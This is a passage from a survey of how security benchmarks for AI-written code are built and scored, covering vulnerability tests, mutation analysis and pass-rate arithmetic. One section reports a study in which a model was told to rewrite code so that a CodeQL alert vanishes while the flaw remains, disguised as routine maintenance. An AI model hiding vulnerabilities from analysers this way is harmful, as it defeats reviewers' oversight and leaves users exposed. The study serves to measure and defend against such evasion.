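SusVibes takes its security tests from the history of real Python projects. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for changes that fixed a vulnerability and added tests. For each change, they took the version before the fix, removed the feature that contained the flaw, and had a language model write a request for that feature without mentioning security. An agent then writes the feature again. The tests added with the fix, some of them revised, show whether the old flaw has returned.

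The current version covers 79 types of weakness, far more than most benchmarks. The strongest combination in the study, the agent program SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions also passed the security tests.

An advantage of these tests is that real programmers made the mistakes and real maintainers decided how to test for them. But a pass shows only that the agent avoided one old mistake. The average reference solution has 175 lines, and the security repair concerns about 30 of them. An agent that rewrites a file upload feature might block the path traversal that once affected the feature but introduce an SQL injection in the code that records the upload. It might even repeat the old mistake in a form that the old attack doesn't trigger.

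Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, criticise SusVibes for overlooking new flaws. Their benchmark, apparently the current version of SecureAgentBench, uses memory errors from C and C++ projects. They also object that SusVibes starts from the last version before the repair, when the flaw may have been in the project for years. To give the agent the same request that the human programmer had got wrong, they searched each project's history for the change that introduced the flaw. They confirmed that change by testing the versions just before and after it with a program that triggers the flaw. This left 254 of the original 4,993 vulnerabilities, and further checks reduced the number to 105.

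Chen and colleagues use the same triggering program to test whether an agent's code contains the historical flaw, then scan the code with Semgrep for new problems. They call code with Semgrep findings "suspicious" rather than vulnerable, because analysers raise false alarms. They count code as secure only if it is neither vulnerable nor suspicious. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure code in 23.8% of tasks.

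The cautious label is sensible, but Semgrep may not help much here. In the study by Tang and colleagues, also on C and C++ projects, it flagged repaired cases about as often as vulnerable ones. The comparison isn't exact, because Chen and colleagues count only new findings in the agent's changes. If Semgrep is similarly uninformative here, the 23.8% leaves out some sound code and includes some with new flaws. To catch new flaws more reliably, someone would have to read each agent's code and write attacks for it.

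### Secure code that fails

Attack tests can also fail secure code, usually because they require something the task never mentioned. In *Agent Security League*, a study for the security company Endor Labs, Compagna (2026) judged 21 of the original 200 SusVibes tasks unfeasible because their security tests require the exact wording of an error message in the official repair, which an agent could only guess.

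One of these tasks comes from Jinja, a tool that fills in templates for web pages. Attackers could slip a script into a page through an attribute name that contained spaces. The official fix rejects such names with the message "Spaces are not allowed", and the test checks for those words. One agent wrote a broader check that also rejected the hostile name, but with an error about an invalid character, so its code failed the test.

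These tasks can't explain the low scores on SusVibes. The highest joint pass rate in the original study was 12.5%, and counting all 21 tasks as passes would raise it to 23% at most. Zhao and colleagues also had people check every security test in the current version and revise those that depended on one way of writing the repair.

In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) prepared a benchmark in which agents find and repair vulnerabilities. To check the tests, they had panels of language models examine the agents' repairs, then reviewed by hand the cases where a panel disagreed with the tests. Some tests had rejected valid repairs for being built differently from the reference, so the researchers replaced those tests with checks of behaviour. Other tests had accepted incomplete repairs, so the researchers added attacks to them.

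Even a test of behaviour needs a rule about what is forbidden. Such a rule is especially hard to write for resource exhaustion (CWE-400), in which an attacker uses up a server's memory or processing time. In a clear case from BaxBench's calculator scenario, the request `10**10**10` is only ten characters long, but the answer has ten billion digits, so the server should refuse to calculate it.

The machine-written attacks often just send many requests at once and measure memory use. But a server can legitimately use more memory when it is busy, and protection against floods of requests often belongs in the web server's settings rather than the application. When von Arx and colleagues had security tests reviewed, at least one expert rejected every test of this type. The researchers also considered many of BaxBench's own resource exhaustion tests unreliable, and left resource exhaustion out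 of their main comparison. Including it lowers the scores slightly.

Cautious code can also fail functional tests, which lowers the joint pass rate. Farinha had Claude Opus 4.5 build each of the 28 BaxBench scenarios in a single Python framework, giving it a set of security requirements for each. With the requirements, the share of working solutions that withstood every attack rose from 65% to 86%. But the number of working solutions fell from 26 to 21, so the number that both worked and withstood the attacks rose only from 17 to 18.

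Six solutions failed functional tests that the versions without the requirements had passed. In four cases the code was stricter than the tests allowed. One server required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used `pass1`. Another rejected a login request for containing a field that isn't in the specification. Farinha developed the tool that supplied the requirements, and the experiment had only one solution per scenario, so the size of the security gain is uncertain. The evidence for the conflicts with the tests is stronger, because they follow directly from the code and the test values.

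Other functional tests were wrong. In a BaxBench scenario about animated images, von Arx and colleagues found a test that read a duration in milliseconds as if it were in seconds, so it passed only the few programs that had set the duration incorrectly.

Strict code can also stop an attack test from finishing. One test in BaxBench's login scenario has to log in before it can attack, and if the server refuses the login, the test ends without a verdict. In Farinha's experiment, at least one security test failed to finish for 10 of the 28 solutions written with the requirements, compared with 5 of those written without them. Two scenarios are designed so that no solution ever gets a complete verdict.

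The joint score counts a working solution as secure if no attack succeeds, even if some attacks never finished. Farinha also tried a prompt that names the weaknesses under test, and 23 of the 28 solutions counted as both working and secure. But only 17 of the 28 had completed every security test without a successful attack, so at least six of the 23 counted as secure without a complete security check.

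## Mutation analysis: measuring what a security test misses

When von Arx and colleagues wrote a second set of attacks for BaxBench, each set caught flaws that the other missed. But comparing the two sets can't reveal flaws that both miss. Mutation analysis avoids this problem by starting from known flaws. A tester takes a secure program, deliberately breaks it in several ways, and counts how many of the broken versions fail the tests and how many pass undetected.

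### The method and its two assumptions

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, proposed the method for ordinary bugs. It works like this:

1. Start with a program that passes all its tests.
2. Make many copies, each with one small change, such as `<` in place of `<=` or a deleted line. These copies are the mutants, and the rules for making the changes are mutation operators.
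3. Run the tests on every mutant.
4. Count the mutants that fail at least one test.

If *M* is the number of mutants, *D* the number that the tests detect, and *E* the number that behave exactly like the original on every input, then

mutation score = *D* / (*M* − *E*)

The formula subtracts *E* because no test can detect an equivalent mutant. If a tool makes 100 mutants, of which ten are equivalent, and the tests detect 72, the score is 72 / (100 − 10) = 80%. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so finding *E* often means sorting the surviving mutants by hand. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent.

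Real faults often involve more than one changed symbol, so the method needs two assumptions. The first is that programmers are competent, which Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, take to mean that a program by someone who understands the task is "close" to a correct one even when it is wrong. The second is the coupling effect: tests sensitive enough to detect all the simple faults will also detect more complex ones. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward saw no hope of proving this and treated it as an empirical principle.

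The first assumption fits security less well than ordinary bugs. A programmer who never thought about attackers leaves out the whole defence, which is more than a small slip in a nearly secure program. Removing a one-line defence is still a small change, but many defences are longer. Wu and colleagues report a median of 18 lines of code related to the security repair in LSCBench, although that benchmark favours large repairs.

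### A file handler and eight mutants

The made-up function below is a safer version of the earlier download function. Each user has a folder and may not read files outside it.

```python
from pathlib import Path
FOLDER = Path("/srv/app/files")

def download(user, owner, name):
    if user != owner:
        raise PermissionError
    home = FOLDER / owner
    path = (home / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(home):
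        raise PermissionError
    if path.name.startswith("."):
        raise PermissionError
    return path.read_bytes()
```

The login session supplies `user`, while `owner` and `name` come from the web address. Usernames contain only letters. `resolve()` finds where a path really leads after following any `../` and any symbolic link (a file that redirects to another file). Each user's folder contains a settings file whose name begins with a full stop, and the last check protects that file.

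Each of the eight mutants weakens one defence. The tester logs in as a user called ann, asks for files under ann's own address, and tries three attacks:

| Mutant | `../../../../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | `../anna/tax.pdf` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Omits the folder check | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| 2. Checks the path without resolving it | Leaks | Blocks | Leaks |
| 3. Rejects names containing `..` instead of checking the folder | Blocks | Leaks | Blocks |
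| 4. Compares paths as text, so that anna's folder seems to be inside ann's | Blocks | Blocks | Leaks |
| 5. Allows any file inside the shared folder | Blocks | Blocks | Leaks |
| 6. Resolves `../` but not symbolic links | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| 7. Omits the comparison of user and owner | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| 8. Omits the check for the settings file | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

A suite with only the standard attack, in the first column, detects two of the eight mutants, so its mutation score is 25%. Adding the request for `/etc/passwd` raises the score to 3/8, or 37.5%. Adding the request for anna's tax file instead raises it to 4/8, or 50%. The tax file request also detects every mutant that the standard attack detects, so a tester who includes it could drop the standard attack here without lowering the score. All three attacks together detect five mutants, or 62.5%.

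The surviving mutants suggest which tests to write next. Mutant 6 needs a test with a symbolic link in ann's folder that points outside it, mutant 7 needs one that sends a request to anna's address while ann is logged in, and mutant 8 needs one that requests the settings file.

A benchmark that targets path traversal probably wouldn't include mutants 7 and 8, since they concern other rules. Without them, the same three attacks score 5/6, or 83%. Reports should therefore list the mutants behind a mutation score, just as they should list the weaknesses tested behind a security pass rate.

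This function also has an equivalent mutant that is easy to recognise. Replacing `FOLDER / owner` with `FOLDER / user` changes the code but not the behaviour, because the function reaches that line only if `owner` and `user` are equal. If the tester counted this as a ninth mutant, even a perfect suite could score at most 8/9.

### Whether mutants stand in for real faults

Early evidence for the coupling effect came from DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, who reported that tests built for single changes also caught about 22,000 mutants with several changes each. In the early 1990s Jeff Offutt tested the idea more systematically with mutants that combined two or three changes, and tests for the single changes caught nearly all of these too. *The Theory of Composite Faults* excludes from the coupling effect faults that interact so strongly that the combination behaves differently from its parts. The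 paper would treat such combinations as separate faults. This work doesn't show that mutants resemble the mistakes people make.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared about 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it. If mutants are good substitutes, adding that test should also catch more mutants, and it did for 73% of the faults. But when the added test ran no new lines of code, it caught only two more mutants on average.

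The researchers examined the other 95 faults by hand. Existing mutation operators were too weak to imitate 25 of them, and new operators would have helped with seven. No obvious operator could have imitated the remaining 63, more than half of which involved a wrong algorithm. One of the seven matters for security because its repair passed a tooltip's text through a function that makes it safe to put into HTML. Leaving out such a call is a typical cause of cross-site scripting, but the standard operators had no rule for removing a call while keeping its argument. A test suite could therefore have a perfect mutation score on standard mutants without ever testing for a missing call of this kind.

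Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and found that suites with higher mutation scores detected more real faults. This link was stronger than the one for statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) objected that this comparison ignored suite size. A bigger suite catches more mutants and more real faults because it has more tests.

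They repeated the analysis on 231 Java faults and 68 C faults, drawing 10,000 suites for each suite size. When suites of different sizes were mixed, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. Among suites of equal size, the correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

But the suites with the highest mutation scores were still better at detecting faults. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top tenth with randomly chosen suites of the same size and found a statistically significant difference for 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults. For these faults, the top suites improved detection by an average of 11% in Java and 46% in C. A few mutants seem to account for most of this improvement. Half of the faults had at least one mutant whose behaviour was at least 90% similar to the fault's, but fewer than 1%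 of all mutants were this similar, and the rest mostly added noise to the score.

For a security benchmark, the surviving mutants are more useful than the mutation score. A score of 80% doesn't mean the attacks would catch 80% of insecure answers, and comparing the scores of two attack suites is risky if one suite is much larger. But a tester who reads the surviving mutants and adds attacks for them will probably improve the suite.

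Language models have since made mutants somewhat more realistic. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) measured how closely the test failures caused by mutants match those caused by real bugs. This measure, the coupling rate, was 23.5% for PIT and 38.9% for Major, two widely used rule-based tools, and just over 50% for the best methods based on language models.

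The closest evidence on security is from *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023). They took 45 real Java vulnerabilities, each with tests that demonstrate it, and used CodeBERT, a small language model, to make mutants of the repaired code. A mutant "mimics" a vulnerability if it fails exactly the same tests as the vulnerable code. One vulnerability was a path traversal flaw, repaired with a check for `.` and `..` in an address. A mutant brought the flaw back by running the check on a different variable.

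For 40 of the 45 vulnerabilities, at least one mutant failed at least one of the tests that demonstrate the flaw. Exact mimics existed for only 25, and they made up 3.9% of all the mutants. A general tool's mutants fail to mimic many real vulnerabilities, and most of the mutants have little to do with them. Operators written for security, such as "omit the folder check", produce fewer irrelevant mutants. But Garg and colleagues point out that writing these operators requires analysing each class of vulnerability by hand, and that existing sets cover only a few classes.

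### Mutants as a test of analysers

The same method can measure a static analyser's recall. The tester inserts known flaws into programs and counts how many the analyser flags. In 2018, Bonett and colleagues did this with muSE, a tool for finding flaws in security analysers for Android apps. In *Why Crypto-detectors Fail* (2022), Ami and colleagues applied the idea to tools that look for misuse of cryptography. Their framework, MASC, tested nine detectors with 20,303 mutants, according to *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026).

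Mutants are useful because researchers can make many of them, whereas real vulnerabilities with known locations are scarce. But inserting a flaw doesn't always work. *MuSe* (2026), a similarly named tool for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), has six security operators and generated 350,493 mutants. It failed to insert the vulnerability in 20 of the 384 cases checked. If nobody removed such cases, an analyser that correctly passed them would seem to have missed a flaw. The analyser Slither had a recall of 81% for one of the six flaws, in which a contract makes several calls inside a loop.

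In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) changed the code around a flaw but left the flaw in place. An analyser that reported the flaw before the change should still report it afterwards. They started with 172 data flows in real JavaScript packages, each running from an untrusted source to a dangerous operation and each correctly reported by CodeQL. Most involved path traversal or command injection.

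Claude Opus 4.7 received CodeQL's alert but not its rules. The model rewrote one function along each flow, with instructions to make the alert disappear while keeping the vulnerability, and to make the change look like routine maintenance. It had three independent attempts per flow. One researcher checked every attempt by hand, and a second checked all the apparent successes and a tenth of the rest.

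| | Rewrites with the alert in view | Ordinary refactoring |
|---|---|---|
| Valid attempts | 514 | 516 |
| Attempts after which the alert disappeared | 70 (13.6%) | 0 |
| Flows that lost their alert at least once | 26.2% | 0% |
| Median number of lines changed | 3 | 14 |

In the second column, the same model tidied up the same functions without being told about the alert or the vulnerability. It changed more lines, but CodeQL reported the flaw every time.

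All 70 successes depended on seven gaps in CodeQL's analysis, and one gap accounted for 43 of them. In 64 cases, the gap was in a library function that CodeQL tracked only when it was used in certain ways. A newer release of CodeQL missed the same 70. Of the 30 successful rewrites that Cao and colleagues could test on all three of their analysis tools, 16 escaped all three.

Cao and colleagues show that a vanished alert is weak evidence of a repair if someone has been editing the code to get rid of it. Their 26% figure is not an estimate of how much vulnerable AI-written code CodeQL misses. The refactoring results suggest that it is too high for code whose author isn't trying to remove an alert. But the study also left out every vulnerability that CodeQL had missed to begin with, and Tang and colleagues found that these were the large majority in C and C++ projects.

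### One pair of programs or many mutants

Several benchmarks for AI-written code already use a small form of mutation analysis, which involves running their tests on one secure and one insecure program. For each CWEval task, for example, Peng and colleagues wrote a secure reference solution and at least one insecure one.

The pipeline by von Arx and colleagues makes its own pairs of secure and vulnerable solutions. GPT-5 first runs an attack on a sample solution and decides whether the attack's verdict is right. It then repairs the solution if it was vulnerable, or introduces the vulnerability if it was secure. For this step, GPT-5 has a plain-language description of the flaw but not the attack's code, so it can't tailor the change to the attack. The pipeline discards the new version if it breaks a functional test. If the attack gives the wrong verdict, GPT-5 revises the attack and tries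 again with a different sample solution.

LSCBench pairs real vulnerable code with its official repair. The decoy is the vulnerable code with the repair pasted in as comments, which makes it an equivalent mutant: it behaves the same as the original. It can expose tests that match text, but not tests that omit an attack.

Running a test on one safe and one vulnerable function can expose a useless test, such as one that passes or fails everything, but it amounts to a mutation score based on a single mutant. Suppose the benchmark for the file handler used the safe function and mutant 1, which has no folder check. The standard attack fails against the safe function and succeeds against mutant 1, so it passes the control with a score of 1/1, or 100%, even though it misses six of the eight mutants.

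A suite with a recall of *r* catches all of *n* randomly chosen insecure programs with probability *r*ⁿ. A suite that catches half of all insecure programs would therefore pass a control with one such program 50% of the time, but would catch all of eight programs only 0.4% of the time. Real mutants are less informative than this, because testers don't choose them at random and a suite tends to catch or miss similar mutants together.

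A test suite's success on the pair of programs it was developed with is also partly built in, because developers revise or discard attacks until the remaining ones distinguish the two programs. To measure what the suite misses, they need mutants that they didn't use when writing it.

*HardSecBench* (2026), a security benchmark for AI-written hardware code, has tasks in C and Verilog. It started with 1,170 tasks and dropped 246 that didn't meet its thresholds, which included a mutation score of at least 50%. The remaining 924 tasks have an average score of 70.2%, so even after this filtering the tests miss about three mutants in ten. Some of the missed mutants may be equivalent to the original code. The five mutation operators make general changes, such as altering a constant or reversing a condition. A mutant that computes the wrong number isn't necessarily insecure, so the score reflects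 how sensitive the tests are to faults in general more than how many attacks they would catch.

*Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (2026), which assesses AI-written plans for testing hardware designs, used fewer mutants but chose them more carefully. It used four security mutants for each task, 124 in total, with faults such as a missing authorization check or an unsafe state after a reset. Each mutant needed an input that exposes its fault and a formal proof that it differs from the original design. The four mutants for each task also had to be proven different from each other. These checks removed equivalent and duplicate mutants before any AI-written tests were run, so the results couldn't influence the choice of mutants. Such proofs would be much harder to get for a whole web application.

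For software, *SecProbe* (2026) uses a language model to plan the tests for each task. It prompts the model for security mutations that are not equivalent to the original, and requires hidden tests that can distinguish a real defence, like the safe file handler's, from superficial filtering, like mutant 3's.

### Mutants written to pass the tests

A tester can also look for gaps directly by asking for a faulty program that passes the existing tests. Kiele and colleagues gave language models a programming problem, a correct solution and its tests, and asked for a subtle bug that the tests would miss. The problems came from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems that average 7.7 and 3 tests per problem, respectively.

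To check whether a surviving mutant was faulty, they ran it on EvalPlus, which extends the two sets to 80 and 35 times as many tests. A mutant counted as a verified fault if it passed all the original tests but failed at least one of the new ones.

| Share of mutants that were verified faults | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Model doesn't see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
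| Rule-based tool (mutmut) | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The models were trying to get past the tests, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary bugs escape them. But for most of these problems, a model could find a hole in the tests in one try. These tests checked only whether code works, but most attack suites for a single weakness are about as small, so a similar search would probably find holes in them too.

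A security version would need its own way to check whether surviving programs are really vulnerable. Kiele and colleagues could use EvalPlus because someone had already written a much larger set of tests, but security benchmarks seldom have a second, stronger set of attacks. Without one, a person would have to confirm that each surviving program is vulnerable, for instance by writing an attack that works on it. That attack could then be added to the suite.

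Mutants can also reveal tests that are too strict. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthens the tests of functional coding benchmarks, sorts altered solutions by whether they are still correct. If an incorrect solution passes, the tests have missed an error. They are too strict if they reject a correct solution because it differs from the reference solution. The same method would suit security tests. A tester could write several secure versions of the file handler that build the path differently or reject bad requests with different errors, and all of them should pass. This check would have caught the problem in Compagna's 21 unfeasible SusVibes tasks, whose tests required the exact wording of an error message.

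### Faults that nobody thought to insert

A mutation score depends on which faults the tester inserts and how many of each. Suppose someone added ten more mutants of the file handler, each leaving out the folder check in a slightly different way. The standard attack would catch all ten, and its score would rise from 2/8 (25%) to 12/18 (67%), although the suite hadn't changed. Grouping similar mutants and reporting a result for each defence would prevent this, much as reporting a separate pass rate for each weakness does for a benchmark.

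Missing requirements are a harder problem, because all eight mutants weaken defences the original function has and can't represent one it lacks. Suppose the site's owner wants users to lose access to their files when their subscription ends. No line in the function enforces this, so there is nothing to remove, and a suite could detect all eight mutants without testing for it.

Real software has the same gap. LocalAI's official repair added a check that a file is inside the models folder. A tester can now delete that check to make a mutant, but couldn't have done so before anyone noticed the flaw, because the check didn't exist. Mutation operators change existing code, so they help least with the unstated policies that the agents in LSCBench often violated.

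A tester can still create such a mutant once someone has stated the rule. Rules could come from the security model that Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues wrote for their tennis court service. If the model includes a rule that managers may change bookings only at their own courts, the tester can build a reference version that enforces the rule, remove the enforcement and see whether any test fails.

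## How results are counted

A benchmark's score depends on which programs it counts and how many attempts the model gets, so the same verdicts can produce very different percentages, even if every verdict is right.

### Three scores for the same programs

Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of ten tasks, and neither the functional tests nor the security check makes any mistakes. These are made-up results for the 100 programs:

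| | Passes the security check | Fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Doesn't work | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

- The security pass rate is 55/100 = 55%.
- The joint pass rate is 30/100 = 30%.
- The share secure among working programs is 30/70 = 43%.

A developer who tests each program and throws away the broken ones would keep 70, of which 43% are secure. The joint pass rate is how often a request produces a program that both works and is secure. The security pass rate is the highest of the three but the least useful, because nearly half of the programs that pass the security check don't work.

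Publishing the functional and security pass rates separately doesn't tell readers how many programs pass both checks. If 70% of programs work and 55% pass the security check, the share that do both could be anywhere from 25% to 55%. It can't exceed the smaller of the two rates, and since they add up to 125%, at least 25% of the programs must do both. These limits hold only if both rates come from the same programs. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, most studies of methods for making models write safer code measured function on one set of tasks and security on another.

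The joint pass rate is also easy to confuse with the share of working programs that are secure. The best combination in SusVibes had a joint pass rate of 11.8%, and Zhao and colleagues report that 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. These figures are consistent because 57% of its solutions worked, and about a fifth of those were secure.

Ilya Kabanov's July 2026 study, which Checkmarx funded, shows how this confusion arises. Lagonsin gives its main result, 24% to 36%, as a joint pass rate, but Checkmarx's summary page, *The Weather Report*, gives the same figures as the secure share of the working code. If 90% of a model's answers work, a joint pass rate of 30% means that 33% of the working code is secure. If instead 30% of the working code is secure, the joint pass rate is 27%. The difference is small here because nearly all the code worked, but it would be large for a model that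 often writes broken code.

### Why broken code passes

Models sometimes write programs that do nothing, which leaves a security check no flaw to find. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* describes a model that had to write a function that creates text files in a given folder, each containing a random digit. Its first version worked but didn't check the folder's name, so an attacker could make it write elsewhere. The researchers then applied CodeGuard+, a method that steers a model towards secure code as it writes. The new version had no code to create or write files, so it would pass every security test.

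The same study examined 183 cases in which one of four such methods had turned a model's working code into code that passed the analysers but no longer worked. In 143 of them (78%), the code related to the vulnerability had disappeared. Some of the others were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over.

A benchmark can avoid counting most broken programs as secure by treating a program that can't run as a security failure. LSCBench does this, and Wu and colleagues found only 40 broken answers that passed the security tests in 2,700 attempts by six agents. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, had a security pass rate of 25.3% and a joint pass rate of 25.1%. Of its working answers, 27.6% were secure. So the security pass rate doesn't always overstate how secure an agent's working code is, and with tests like these it is nearly the same as the joint pass rate.

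### Three methods under a joint rule

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference when it re-examined three methods for secure code generation. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, SafeCoder trains it further on secure examples, and PromSec repeatedly revises the prompt until an analyser finds no vulnerabilities.

The tasks came from CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark whose unit tests check both function and security. The researchers also ran CodeQL and Bandit on the programs and had GPT-4o judge them. Under their joint rule, a program counts as secure and functional only if CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests all agree. All percentages below are out of the programs each method should have produced, including any it failed to write.

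| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Passed Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| Passed GPT-4o's review | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Passed the unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Published joint result | 7.0% | 10.2% | 15.5% |
| Ran but failed the unit tests | 27.6% | 33.4% | 26.7% |
| Non-functional | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| No program written | 20.6% | 26.6% | 0% |

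Tessa and colleagues describe this as a fall from 66.3% to 7.0% for SVEN, from 54.6% to 10.2% for SafeCoder and from 98.5% to 15.5% for PromSec. They attribute all three starting figures to CodeQL, but in their results the 54.6% for SafeCoder comes from Bandit, and CodeQL's figure is 64.8%.

A bigger problem is that the joint result is higher than the unit test result for all three methods. This should be impossible, because a program must pass the unit tests to satisfy every checker. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the joint result almost exactly matches GPT-4o's figure, so the researchers may have counted only GPT-4o's verdicts. Under their stated rule, the joint pass rates would be at most 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3%, which would make the fall even steeper.

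A joint rule rejects broken code as well as vulnerable code, and it rejects good code whenever any one checker raises a false alarm. If four checkers each wrongly rejected 10% of good programs, independently, the rule would reject 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, of them. So a fall this large doesn't mean that CodeQL missed vulnerabilities in all those programs.

GPT-4o probably raised false alarms, since it rejected about nine in ten of SVEN's programs. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* manually checked 44 programs and found that two other language models had a false positive rate of nearly 50%, while the static analysers missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of the programs. But GPT-4o's false alarms can't explain the fall, because the unit tests alone give even lower figures.

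Broken code explains much more of it. CodeQL flagged only 13.1% of SVEN's expected programs, while 46.0% were non-functional. Even if every flagged program was broken, another 32.9% were broken and passed CodeQL. The same calculation for each method gives these limits:

| | Passed CodeQL | Of these, non-functional |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 32.9% to 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 28.3% to 37.0% |
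| PromSec | 98.5% | 58.5% to 60.0% |

Programs that couldn't run made up 50% to 69% of those that passed CodeQL for SVEN, 44% to 57% for SafeCoder and about 60% for PromSec. Most of the rest failed the unit tests. Those tests check function and security together, so the published figures don't show how many of these programs were vulnerable and how many just gave wrong answers.

Some of the "non-functional" programs may have been good code in the wrong form. One task asked for a function called `create_private_key`. PromSec produced a script that generated a suitable key, but the code wasn't in a function, so the tests couldn't call it. But in another task, PromSec's code treated a web request as a dictionary and crashed on the first line that used it. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated that program secure.

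Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. That ratio compares security alone with security and function combined, so much of it reflects how often the code didn't work. The models were also old or small, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and the seven-billion-parameter CodeLlama. Current models write broken code far less often, so the same counting mistake would inflate their scores much less. In Kabanov's study, for example, 83% to 95% of answers worked, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation of models.

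A strict joint rule can also be too harsh, because it gives a program that fails one unit test out of ten the same score as an empty file. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* proposes a score called SAFE, which gives partial credit to programs that contain no detected vulnerability and pass some of their unit tests, though very little to those that pass only a few. On one benchmark, PromSec made GPT-3.5's code more secure but lowered its strict joint pass rate from 32% to 24%. Its SAFE score also fell, from 44% to 38%, so the all-or-nothing rule doesn't fully explain the drop.

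### Answers that were never written

Tessa and colleagues count a missing answer as a failure. This is sensible for a joint pass rate, since a developer who gets no code has nothing to use, but it is misleading for a security pass rate because it treats code that was never written as insecure.

In a second experiment, the comments in the prompts were rewritten to resemble a beginner's questions. For SVEN, the share of expected programs that passed CodeQL then fell from 66.3% to 49.6%, because SVEN wrote only 55.5% of the expected programs, down from 79.4%. Among the programs it wrote, the share that passed rose from 84% to 89%. For SafeCoder, the pass rate fell from 64.8% to 37.3% of expected programs, but only from 88% to 82% of those written.

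Leaving out missing answers has the opposite risk, because a model that refuses every difficult request could get an excellent score. Reporting the number of missing answers separately lets readers calculate the rate either way.

### One attempt or fifty

Many benchmarks let a model try each task several times and count the task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. CWEval's score for this is func-sec@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. Suppose a model writes *n* programs for a task, and *b* of them both work and pass the security check. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*,

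func-sec@*k* = the average over all tasks of 1 − C(*n* − *b*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The fraction is the probability that all *k* programs drawn at random from the *n* fail. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one succeeds. When *k* is 1, the formula reduces to the average of *b*/*n*, which is the joint pass rate if every task has the same number of programs.

The 30 successes in the made-up set could be distributed over the ten tasks like this:

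| Tasks | Successes per task, out of 10 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 40% | 98% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average (func-sec@*k*) | 3 | 30% | 50% | 60% |

For a task with four successes, the value at *k* = 5 is 1 − C(6, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 6/252 = 98%. The score doubles from 30% to 60% between one attempt and ten, although the programs are the same. The increase depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. If every task had three successes, func-sec@5 would be 92%, but if three tasks had ten successes each and the others had none, the score would stay at 30% at any *k*.

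The best of 50 attempts shows whether a model can write a secure solution at all. This helps researchers tell whether the model lacks the ability or just doesn't write secure code reliably. But a developer benefits only if they can pick out the secure program among the 50, which requires a good security test. A developer who keeps the first program that works may end up with an insecure one, even if a later attempt would have been secure.

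In the CWEval study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, the newest flagship models, given one attempt per task, produced working code at a rate 13 to 28 points higher than code that was both working and secure. With 50 attempts, the gap was smaller in every model family because more tasks had at least one answer that both worked and was secure.

The study's findings about progress also depended on the number of attempts. At one attempt, the gap for Google's newest flagship was 2.7 points narrower than for its first, a difference that could be due to chance. At 50 attempts, it was 10.7 points narrower, a statistically significant improvement. The middle generation of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models showed no significant change at one attempt, but a gap 4 to 7 points wider at 50. Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest that these models could no longer write any secure answer to some tasks, although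 their typical answer was no less secure than before.

For software in use, the probability that every program is secure often matters more, because an attacker needs only one flaw. In the made-up set, five programs drawn for the same task would all succeed only on the two tasks with ten successes, so this stricter score is 20%. If a model writes secure code 90% of the time, 50 attempts at one task will almost certainly include a secure program. But if it writes 50 different functions for an application, the probability that all of them are secure is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, assuming independent errors.

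### One vulnerability at three sizes

LSCBench turns each of its 150 vulnerabilities into tasks of three sizes, which let Wu and colleagues check whether an agent avoids the same vulnerability consistently. Claude Fable 5, the best agent, succeeded on 25.1% of the tasks, but succeeded at all three sizes for only 12% of the vulnerabilities.

| Sizes at which the answer worked and was secure | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi-K3 |
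|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 103 |
| One | 19 | 23 |
| Two | 20 | 21 |
| All three | 18 | 3 |

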